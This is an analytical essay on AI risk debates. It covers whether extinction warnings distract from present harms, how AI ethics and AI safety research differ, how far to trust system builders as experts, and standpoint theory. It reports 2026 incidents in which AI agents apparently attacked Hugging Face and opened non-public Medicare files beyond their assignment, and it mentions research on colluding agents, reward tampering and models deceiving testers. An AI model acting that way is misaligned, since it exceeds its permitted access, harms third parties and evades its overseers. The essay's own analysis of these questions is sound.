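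- *impacts*: whether society feels the effects now or much later;
- *certainty*: whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate about it;
- *extremity*: whether researchers study effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a single pair of definitions can mix them. One pair that Prunkl and Whittlestone examined defines near-term problems by timing, as those society is "grappling with" today, and long-term problems by the type of system, as those that depend on far more advanced AI.

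The confusion has led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings in *Superintelligence* by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance.

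Some problems don't fit the division between present harms and catastrophic risks. The Hugging Face break-in involved existing systems and did immediate, well-documented damage, but it alarmed people mainly because of what stronger systems might do. Today's data-intensive products may slowly change what people regard as private, with effects that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their research on the lasting effects of current or near-future systems, and suspected that the field had neglected these effects because it used only two categories.

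### When smaller harms add up

Kasirzadeh argues that present harms could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. She calls the familiar scenario, in which a superintelligent system suddenly causes disaster, the *decisive* hypothesis. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already made the related claim that harms from existing systems may worsen other existential risks.

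Kasirzadeh's method comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads through the connections, grows as other systems build on the error, and may push the whole system past a threshold. Banks, power stations and governments already fail in this way. She adds AI to each of them in a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

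The story takes place in 2040 and involves no superintelligent machine. Nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, convincing fakes have ruined public debate, and criminals use household devices to attack infrastructure. Governments monitor their citizens, who no longer trust them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people disbelieve official instructions, countries are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

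Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that earlier civilisations were far less connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can now become global. Critics might also say that nobody could track so many interacting causes. She agrees that this would be difficult, but sees that as a reason to build monitoring systems and simulations. Her decisive risk hypothesis calls for central control of advanced AI development, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, while her accumulative risk hypothesis calls for a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings.

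If Kasirzadeh is right, an official who investigates automated surveillance may also be working on existential risk, and the choice between the two agendas partly disappears. The scenario shows that such a chain of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Much of the danger in it also comes from engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids, which AI safety researchers already worry about. She also acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. A bank's biased refusal of a loan is unjust even if it never weakens a civilisation, but it would come near the bottom if regulators ranked harms by how much they contribute to collapse.

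### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics also claim that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms people already suffer. A House of Lords committee and Nature have both warned of this. The claim could be false even if present harms deserve to come first. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested it and found little sign of the effect in ordinary readers.

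In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants (9,300 American and 1,500 British). They assigned each person to read five short news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

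Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both kinds as about equal. The extinction stories raised the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of immediate harms, compared with reading nothing, was less consistent:

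| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

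The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the stories had no effect. The values here are corrected for the number of tests, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The only clear result is an increase in concern, but Hoes and Gilardi later decided that the question behind it didn't separate likelihood from impact. The only decrease is also the largest change, but it just misses the threshold, and the third experiment, which had more participants, didn't reproduce it. On balance, these results are evidence against the distraction claim, but weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says, less carefully, that the distraction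 claim "simply is not true".

Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas a minister with one budget has to choose between them. Nor can a few minutes of reading reproduce the effect of years of headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, reasonably concludes that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

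Studies of the news give a partial view of the public agenda. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage focused markedly more on danger after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, often mentioning "AI risks" without specifying who was at risk or from what. Allaham and colleagues used a language model to identify 47,731 negative effects of AI in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. But existential risks came only fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-related and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones.

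Such rankings depend on how researchers define the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second analysis covering six countries, grouped environmental and socioeconomic risks into one category, which ranked first. Both samples also exclude articles behind paywalls. Researchers cannot tell from any ranking how much more journalists would have written about bias if nobody had warned of extinction.

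Campaigners have their own reason to doubt that extinction risk crowds out other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

The evidence on policy is mostly examples. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew, and AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. Swoboda and colleagues conclude from this that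 the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs are possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the pause letter, but readers can check the examples. The greater weakness is that steady funding doesn't rule out distraction, because funding might otherwise have grown.

Neither the experiments nor the studies of news coverage measure money or legislative time, the scarce resources critics had in mind. Institutions do sometimes stop focusing on one kind of harm, as the British government did when it announced that its AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. But the government cited security as the reason, two years after the extinction statement, and the timing alone can't show that talk of extinction caused the change. A direct test would track grants and committee hearings by topic for several years,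 and compare funders and parliaments that took up the warnings about extinction with similar ones that did not.

### What the two fields study

Research time is also scarce. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, up to July 2025. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they extended an earlier collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories, institutes and other sources.

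Together they listed 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and assigned up to three risks to each. That person did this twice, first with the list for the paper's own field and then with both lists combined, so that ethics papers could be matched to "safety" risks and safety papers to "ethics" risks.

Ethics researchers and safety researchers each study some risks that the other field mostly ignores. Only ethics researchers pay much attention to software that manages workers, people who cannot contest an automated decision, data collection without consent, and the unequal effects of AI's environmental damage. Safety researchers do nearly all the work on AI agents that collude, systems that improve themselves, systems that tamper with the signal used to train them, and models whose written reasoning does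 not reflect how they reached an answer.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven categories that both fields study:

1. systems whose workings or decisions people can't interpret or explain;
2. wrong specifications of what a system should do or can do;
3. unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce;
4. inadequate governance;
5. lack of transparency about data;
6. changes in data that make a trained system unreliable;
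7. malicious use.

Ethics and safety researchers can work on the same topic for different purposes. Both want explanations of AI systems, but ethics researchers want them so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent failures. Their methods also differ, since ethics researchers often work with the people a system affects and safety researchers hardly ever do.

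Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers on AI safety and AI ethics have become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They measured the average similarity between the two fields' abstracts, using a program that converts each abstract into numbers representing its meaning. They warn that some of the recent increase in similarity may come from researchers in both fields using the same AI tools to write.

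Their comparison has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. An abstract reveals little about why a paper was written. The sample leaves out blog posts, where much discussion of AI safety takes place, and ethics papers published outside the two conferences. They had to sort everything into two fields, and they excluded the sociotechnical approach to safety, where the fields most obviously overlap. The two collections also don't correspond to present harms and catastrophe. Most of the safety papers deal with problems such as flawed specifications, unreliable tests and unfamiliar data, and much of this work would be useful to a hospital that relies on diagnostic software. A smaller group deals with explicitly catastrophic dangers such as weapons development.

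Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the fields deal with each other. In *radical confrontation*, each tries to discredit the other. In *disengagement*, researchers avoid the disagreement and continue their technical work. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, the fields share a platform but pursue separate agendas. The Bletchley Declaration comes close to this, with respectful language about fairness alongside a joint programme on frontier risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the fourth, *critical bridging*, in which researchers work together on shared problems and state openly where they still disagree, but they accept that confrontation may be better where a compromise would weaken the rules.

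They deliberately set aside cases in which the aims of the two fields are incompatible. Richards and colleagues gave the example of limits on the open release of AI models. These would make it harder for a dangerous system to spread beyond human control, but they could also make it harder for outsiders to examine the models and for small companies to compete with large ones. A government considering such a limit can't satisfy both concerns by spending more money. It has to judge how dangerous the models are, and most of the people who have studied them from the inside work for the companies that build them.

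## What is the case for relying on the people who build the systems?

A government that has to decide whether a model is safe to release needs someone to tell it what the model can do. The argument for asking the builders goes like this:

1. Only people who understand how AI systems work can foresee some of the ways in which they fail.
2. Builders work with new systems before anyone else sees them.
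3. Governments already rely on engineers to judge technical risks in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power.

If all this is true, builders should have the most say about which dangers are real and how likely they are, but no special authority over how much danger is acceptable or whose losses matter most. Their judgments would still affect priorities, because a regulator can use the estimated chance of a disaster to decide which team to fund.

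### Failures that are hard to see from outside

Some failures follow from the way AI systems work and would surprise most people. Designers can rarely measure everything a person cares about, so they have a system maximise a *proxy*, a score made up of the things they can measure. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under mild assumptions, a system that keeps maximising such a proxy eventually makes the person worse off without limit, because it takes value from whatever the proxy leaves out. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding's (2024) report on a meeting at Stanford University, explains the result. A video service that counts only viewing time can improve at first by suggesting better videos, but after that it may gain more minutes only by taking them from sleep, work or friends. People at the meeting questioned how well the proof applies to real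 systems, since it assumes that the things a person cares about are independent of one another.

Laypeople can also misread a safety test they see for themselves. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, describe two examples from 1984. In July, Britain's electricity board crashed a high-speed train into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. The board's chairman said on television that anyone who wasn't convinced by this wouldn't be convinced by anything. In December, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration crashed a remote-controlled Boeing 720 carrying 75 dummies to test a kerosene designed to reduce fires. Fire almost completely destroyed the aircraft, and the newspapers called the fuel a failure.

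Specialists disputed both conclusions. The railway test left out rails beyond the point of impact, which might have pierced the flask, and wheels on the wagon under the flask, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. The aircraft had crashed more severely than planned, some passengers could have escaped, and much of the fuel had not burned. Collins and Evans usually favour listening to a wider range of people, but here they think fewer people should have judged the results. They would have included experts chosen by environmental and safety groups as well as official ones. A demonstration of a chatbot refusing a dangerous request can mislead people in the same way, because the audience doesn't know how many other requests the testers tried.

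Builders also know more than outsiders do, but partly because companies disclose so little. At the Stanford meeting, in November 2023, the researcher Rishi Bommasani presented an index that rated developers on 100 indicators of openness, from the labour and data behind a model to its effects after release. No developer disclosed those effects for its flagship model. Another speaker, Nathan Lambert, discussed *reward models*, which companies use in training to predict which answers people would approve of. Most are secret, he said, so outsiders can't examine the assumptions behind them. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could learn much of what an employee knows. Early access is therefore a reason to rely on the people who have it, and companies and governments can decide who gets it.

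Other industries provide a precedent for trusting engineers, but not for trusting a manufacturer's engineers alone. Public agencies ran the American crash test, while Britain's electricity board tested its own flask and its chairman announced the conclusion. The British test is closer to how AI companies evaluate their models.

AI engineers also understand their product less well than aircraft engineers do. They write the procedure that trains a model, but not the rules it ends up following, and they discover much of what it can do by testing it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that many researchers expect tests of behaviour to be insufficient, especially for systems that act on their own and might deceive their testers. Researchers in *interpretability* try to explain the computations inside a model. Until they get much further, builders will only partly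 understand how their systems work, although this understanding is supposed to make them the best judges.

### What is a machine learning engineer an expert in?

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) defines an expert on a subject as someone with an extensive body of true beliefs about it and the skill to find true answers to new questions. A reputation for expertise isn't enough, and neither is knowing slightly more than people who know hardly anything. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and leading researchers' views of it thoroughly but may be wrong about the main question. Plenty of people are experts on AI catastrophe in this weaker sense. If one of them puts the probability of catastrophe at 2 percent and another puts it at 90 percent, they can't both be experts in the full sense, and nobody yet knows which of them is.

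Collins and Evans classify experts by what they can do. People with *contributory* expertise can advance a field themselves. People with *interactional* expertise can discuss the field intelligently with those contributors but can't do the work. The usual example is Collins himself. According to a review in American Scientist, he studied physicists searching for gravitational waves until he could pass for an expert in conversation, though he couldn't perform the experiments or work through the mathematics. Managers of large scientific projects often have *referred* expertise: they have contributed to one science and can use that experience to direct work in a related one.

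An engineer who trains language models has contributory expertise in that work. She can tell whether a training run is going wrong and whether a test measures what it is supposed to. She has no comparable knowledge of whether tired nurses will overrule a diagnostic program, how a fraud score changes the way officials treat claimants, or what a government would do after a cyberattack. Collins and Evans argue that scientists have nothing special to contribute outside their own specialisms and should count there as ordinary citizens. They also observe that people just outside a specialism tend to be more certain of its findings than the specialists, because they learn the findings from summaries that leave out the arguments. By this standard, a computer scientist who has never studied catastrophic failures adds less to a warning by signing it than readers might assume from the job title.

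Company leaders vary more in their expertise. Dario Amodei was the first author of a 2016 paper that, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, helped set the early technical agenda of AI safety, so he has at least referred expertise. An investor who buys a large share of an AI company gains power over its models without learning anything about them. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers who buy some sheep farms, which gives them the rights of owners immediately, but who keep the farmers on as managers because only the farmers know about sheep.

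The nature of the subject limits engineers' knowledge too. Collins and Evans expect laboratory work to settle many scientific controversies eventually, but not those in what they call *reflexive historical sciences*. Their example is the study of global warming, a unique course of events in a system too complicated to model accurately. The outcome also depends partly on what people decide to do about it. Catastrophic risk from AI fits this description well. Whether an agent that can shut down a power grid ever does so depends on its design, but also on who can use it, how well operators defend the grid and whether governments act on warnings. In such sciences, Collins and Evans want specialists in politics, regulation and society to join the technical work as experts, in addition to the say that every citizen has.

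### How an outsider can choose between experts

A minister who must choose between two AI experts doesn't have time to become an expert. Goldman asks whether a novice in this position can still have good reasons to trust one expert more than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts assess them (including through formal credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

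Arguments help novices less than they seem to, because novices can't tell whether many of the premises are true. But novices can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, since people can rehearse them. Credentials certify only the skills that the examiners tested, so a doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how models are trained but weak evidence that they can estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

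Goldman is most careful about counting heads. Suppose that an engineer, X, believes a model is dangerous, and call this claim H. Her opinion is evidence for H to the extent that she would be more likely to hold it if it were true than if it were false:

P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)

If a second engineer, Y, agrees with her, the novice should multiply that ratio by another:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)

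When Y believes whatever X believes, the top and bottom of this second fraction both equal one, so his agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if he is 40 percent likely to agree with her whether she is right or wrong. His agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when she is right, perhaps because he ran his own tests.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that engineers are four times as likely to call a model dangerous when it is as when it isn't. One engineer's warning should raise the minister's estimate to about 4 percent. A second engineer's warning should raise it to about 14 percent if that engineer reached the same view independently, but should leave it at about 4 percent if they are only repeating the first.

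The 1,134 entries on the employees' letter of July 2026 therefore shouldn't be counted as 1,134 separate findings. Nearly half of the signatures came from Anthropic, where colleagues can easily influence one another, though those who ran different experiments may have partly independent grounds for concern. Agreement among critics of AI companies who all rely on the same few papers should be discounted for the same reason. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about followers isn't true in general, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady has a point, because people sometimes choose carefully whom to follow, and their choice is then evidence that the person is reliable.

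Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something others don't, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy. Anyone can judge forecasts about AI in the same way once the predicted dates arrive.

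### How well AI specialists forecast

From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the others were specialists in those subjects. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, in which participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

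The organisers hoped that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce agreed estimates, but the two groups did not converge on most of the risks, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. After months of discussion, the median specialist still gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent, according to a machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki.

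By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters performed about equally well across all 38 questions.

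The specialists did better on AI. The Longterm Wiki's summary reports that they gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to the advances that later happened, while the superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. This suggests that people who knew the field had a better sense of how fast it was moving, although both groups thought the advances unlikely. But the comparison leaves out predicted advances that didn't happen, so it favours anyone who expects rapid progress. A forecaster who gave every conceivable breakthrough a 95 percent chance would beat both groups by this measure, even though those forecasts would be useless to a regulator. The institute also selected the specialists for their knowledge of a subject, so they hadn't necessarily built the most advanced models.

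The results weaken appeals to expertise on both sides of this dispute. Critics who dismiss advanced AI as remote can't rely on specialists' past caution, because advances that the specialists on average thought unlikely have since happened. But the same record doesn't prove that builders are right about catastrophe. Forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 are hard to test. If it happens, nobody will be alive to compare them, and if it doesn't, estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent will both still look reasonable. Success at predicting benchmarks is only indirect evidence, because someone who can predict when a model will pass a mathematics test may be unable to predict what governments will do with it.

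Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* raises a more general doubt. It cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same biases as novices. This is a good reason to distrust an engineer's guess about the end of the century, but a much weaker reason to distrust their report that a model completed a dangerous task in yesterday's test.

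### Builders as evaluators in 2026

Keeping track of one's own systems should be easier than forecasting, but OpenAI had trouble doing so in 2026. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had also missed an earlier warning in May, when one of its teams saw an agent from the same experiment reach the internet.

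The people who run a test are evidently not always the first to know that it has gone wrong. But the attack gives little reason to rely less on technical knowledge. Hugging Face is a technology company, OpenAI had the inside information needed to connect the attack with its own experiment, and the independent investigators needed technical skill to work out what the agents had done. The warning in May weakens the case for relying on the builders more, because engineers had seen part of the problem and the company still failed to prevent what followed. To understand why, an investigator would have to ask who received the warning, who had the power to stop the experiment and what they would have lost by stopping it. Specialists in accidents and organisations are better trained to answer those questions than machine learning engineers.

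In the other incident, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after finding out and possibly almost six weeks after. In this case the builder did discover what its agent had done, and it may have needed some of that time to establish which files were involved. Until it told the government, Australian officials couldn't check for damage or warn anyone unless they had noticed the intrusion themselves. Engineers are the right people to determine which files an agent opened, but their training doesn't qualify them to judge how soon a government is entitled to hear about it.

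Two failures at one company can't show how often builders miss dangers. The public record may leave out faults that engineers found and repaired before release, which makes builders look worse than they are, but it also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, which can make them look better. Regulators could estimate the true rate only if companies gave them records of the faults they had caught and independent evaluators searched the same models for others.

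### Why a technical agenda is not enough

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in July 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, argued that institutions were settling their priorities for AI safety research around a technical agenda that could not answer critical questions. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is a former acting director of the White House science office. They noted that the large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models.

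They proposed a *sociotechnical approach*, which means studying an AI system together with the institutions and people around it. For a program that detects benefit fraud, a purely technical study might measure how often it flags an honest claimant. A sociotechnical study would also examine whether caseworkers have time to check its decisions, whether claimants can appeal, and whether the agency saves money when the program makes a mistake. The approach applies equally to catastrophic risks, as the warning at OpenAI in May illustrates.

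Safety engineers run into the same limit. At the Stanford meeting, Shalaleh Rismani of the Mila research institute recommended System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in complicated systems. Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how those could lead to a loss. The method is harder to apply to chatbots, because people can ask them almost anything. It also assumes that the analysts have some control over the system and already know which losses matter. Engineers can carry out most of the analysis, but they can't derive the list of losses from engineering.

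Defenders of technical research can reply that people who study only institutions will miss new kinds of failure. In *goal misgeneralisation*, for example, a system learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. An expert on welfare agencies would have little reason to look for this and couldn't tell whether a company had fixed it. The Hugging Face agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them, and people who studied only the company's rules and incentives might not have expected this. The reply is a convincing reason to include engineers, but not to leave the agenda to them.

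Lazar also wants engineers involved. In his opening remarks at Stanford, he said that the best hope of setting goals such as "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* likewise proposes to extend existing safety research rather than replace it. Tegan Maharaj, who also spoke at the meeting, gave a practical example in which machine learning researchers and epidemiologists built a simulation of how people interact to compare contact-tracing methods during the COVID-19 pandemic. The machine learning researchers needed the epidemiologists because a simulation is only as good as its assumptions about the world.

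Members of such teams don't all need to master every field. Collins and Evans argue that two groups of experts can combine their knowledge if one learns to talk competently with the other, and that the group that has learned to do this must take responsibility for combining the knowledge properly. When engineers hold most of the power over a system, they have reason to learn the language of nurses or caseworkers, because most caseworkers would go unheard if they had to learn machine learning first.

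Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar conclusion by asking what "AI safety" ought to mean. They would include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is bias or mass death. The definition matters because it affects who gets funding and whom policymakers treat as an expert. If AI safety were only a branch of safety engineering, it would exclude work that AI safety researchers value, such as philosophical arguments about why capable systems might seek power and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophic harms should both take part in political discussions of safety.

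Hadfield-Menell uses his own proof about proxies to argue for wider participation. He replaces the proof's one person who cares about several things with several people who each care about something different. If the designers leave one person's concern out of the score, the same mathematics implies that the system will eventually make that person worse off than before. The assumptions are as open to question as they were in the original proof. But if they hold even roughly, engineers can't make a system safe for people without knowing what those people care about, and they won't learn that by studying the model.

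## What can people harmed by AI systems know that their builders do not?

Few people would dispute that benefit claimants know things about a faulty fraud-detection program that its engineers don't. *Standpoint theory* is the stronger claim that people in disadvantaged positions can understand some things about a society better than the people who run it. Feminist philosophers and social scientists have developed it since the 1970s, and it is the most worked-out defence of the view that builders of AI systems need the knowledge of the people those systems harm.

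### What standpoint theory claims

The idea goes back to Hegel, who thought the relationship between master and slave was easier to understand from the slave's side, and to Marx, who looked at society from the position of factory workers. Hartsock (1983) explains Marx's version in *The Feminist Standpoint*. Inside the factory, the worker discovers how the employer profits from what looked, on the labour market, like a fair exchange between two free people. Hartsock applies the same reasoning to the cooking, cleaning and child-raising done by women, which the men who benefit from it can easily overlook.

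Hartsock argued that a ruling group's view of society is "partial and perverse", however good its members' intentions. Because the group has the power to organise everyone's life around that view, the people it rules have to live by it too, and it affects how they think. They need analysis and political struggle to reach a better understanding, which is why Hartsock called a standpoint "achieved rather than obvious".

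Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) offers a more cautious version. According to her *situated knowledge thesis*, people's place in a system of unequal power shapes and limits what they know. Those near the bottom may therefore know different things from those at the top, or know some things better. Wylie holds that this advantage depends on the subject and has to be shown in each case. She also distinguishes a *social location*, which a person simply has, from a *standpoint*, a critical awareness of how social location affects knowledge, including one's own.

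The philosopher Sandra Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that starting research from the lives of marginalised people could improve science. Research teams that repeat an experiment tend to expose a bias that only one of them has, but they won't expose an assumption they all share, and standard scientific methods don't help them look for one. Researchers who start from marginalised people's lives can find questions that their colleagues wouldn't ask. Harding says those lives provide the problems and "not the solutions", which may lie in what policymakers believe and do. Researchers don't have to be marginalised themselves to start there. Her example is Hegel, who was not a slave but studied the relationship between master and slave from the slave's position.

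Some people are both insiders and outsiders. Patricia Hill Collins (1986), in *Learning from the Outsider Within*, begins with Black women who worked as servants in white households. She cites the sociologist Judith Rollins, who took domestic jobs for six months as research. Once, while Rollins was eating lunch in the kitchen, her employers held a conversation as if she weren't there. She wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they showed no sign of noticing. Collins thinks her fellow Black women sociologists can similarly see where the profession's theories leave out people like them. When a colleague generalises about "women", they ask which women. Yet she accepts that a Black women's standpoint may be unclear to Black women themselves, and she gives Black women scholars the job of clarifying it.

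Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, report two standard criticisms of the theory: that it has to treat all members of an oppressed group as essentially alike, and that it assumes they automatically know better. Hartsock left herself open to the first criticism because she set aside differences of race and class to look for what women's lives had in common. She admitted that this could hide the experience of lesbians and women of colour, and later theorists firmly rejected the assumption that members of a group are essentially alike. Hardly anyone defends the idea that oppressed people automatically know better, either. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, notes that it couldn't explain why some marginalised people sincerely accept ideologies that oppress them. Experiencing an injustice doesn't guarantee concern about it. Jakesch and colleagues (2022) found that Americans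 who reported discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness first among values for AI.

Treating a standpoint as an achievement can also make the theory impossible to challenge, because if a claimant defends the fraud program, a theorist can always reply that the claimant hasn't achieved the standpoint yet. Wylie avoids this problem by judging everyone's claims to knowledge, including those of disadvantaged people, by ordinary tests, such as whether they fit detailed evidence, agree with other well-established findings and explain what happened.

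### Why their testimony gets discounted

People's knowledge is of little use to others if nobody believes them. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) describes how prejudice can lead a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants. The listener may miss out on knowledge, and also wrongs the speaker as someone capable of knowing things. Fricker's main example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the defence proves that Tom Robinson, a Black man with a disabled left arm, could not have caused the injuries, but the white jurors still sincerely find him guilty.

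A real example comes from the murder of the London teenager Stephen Lawrence in 1993. His friend Duwayne Brooks was with him and knew where the attackers were last seen. According to the official inquiry, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Epistemic injustice*, the police did not follow up his information energetically, and nobody suggested taking him along to search the area.

Fricker doesn't count every mistake about credibility as an injustice. She imagines an ethicist who distrusts a man's opinion on ethics because a website lists him under medical sciences, when he is an ethicist employed by a medical department. The mistake is innocent, and even if it came from a careless web search, it would be a stupid error rather than an injustice. By this standard, a company that overlooks a warning because it receives 10,000 complaints a day has not committed testimonial injustice, but a benefits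 office that puts less trust in complaints from people with foreign names has. Information is lost in both cases, but hiring more staff to read complaints would fix only the first problem.

People can also receive too much credibility. Fricker describes a family doctor whose patients ask him questions only a specialist could answer and assume he knows the answers. Journalists who ask a machine learning engineer how AI will affect welfare claimants may put her in the same position.

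### Sheep farmers and AIDS patients

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government banned the sale of sheep from the area. The physicists it consulted expected the problem to last no more than three weeks. The farmers, who had no training in nuclear physics, predicted it would last for years, according to Waldman's *The Physicist and the Shepherd*. Restrictions in the British uplands lasted 26 years, according to Nisbet's *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

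The scientists had relied on a false model of how caesium behaves in upland soil. Clay soils bind caesium and keep it away from plants, but in Cumbria's acid, peaty soil the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept eating the grass. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* reports that the scientists also made a mistake in designing a field experiment, when they ignored the farmers' advice that sheep in a fenced plot would not be comparable with sheep on the open hills. *The science of the lambs* opens with a remark that a local representative of the farmers' union made after the forecasts failed: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

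Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* uses the case to argue that people's trust in scientific advice depends on their relationships with the institutions that give it, and on whether they feel it affects their identity. But the farmers' knowledge of sheep and hills came from their work, not from oppression, and Harry Collins and Robert Evans treat them as experts without formal qualifications. The case is therefore good evidence that officials can overlook relevant expertise, but weaker evidence for standpoint theory. The farmers' forecast was correct, but that doesn't show they knew what caesium did in peat.

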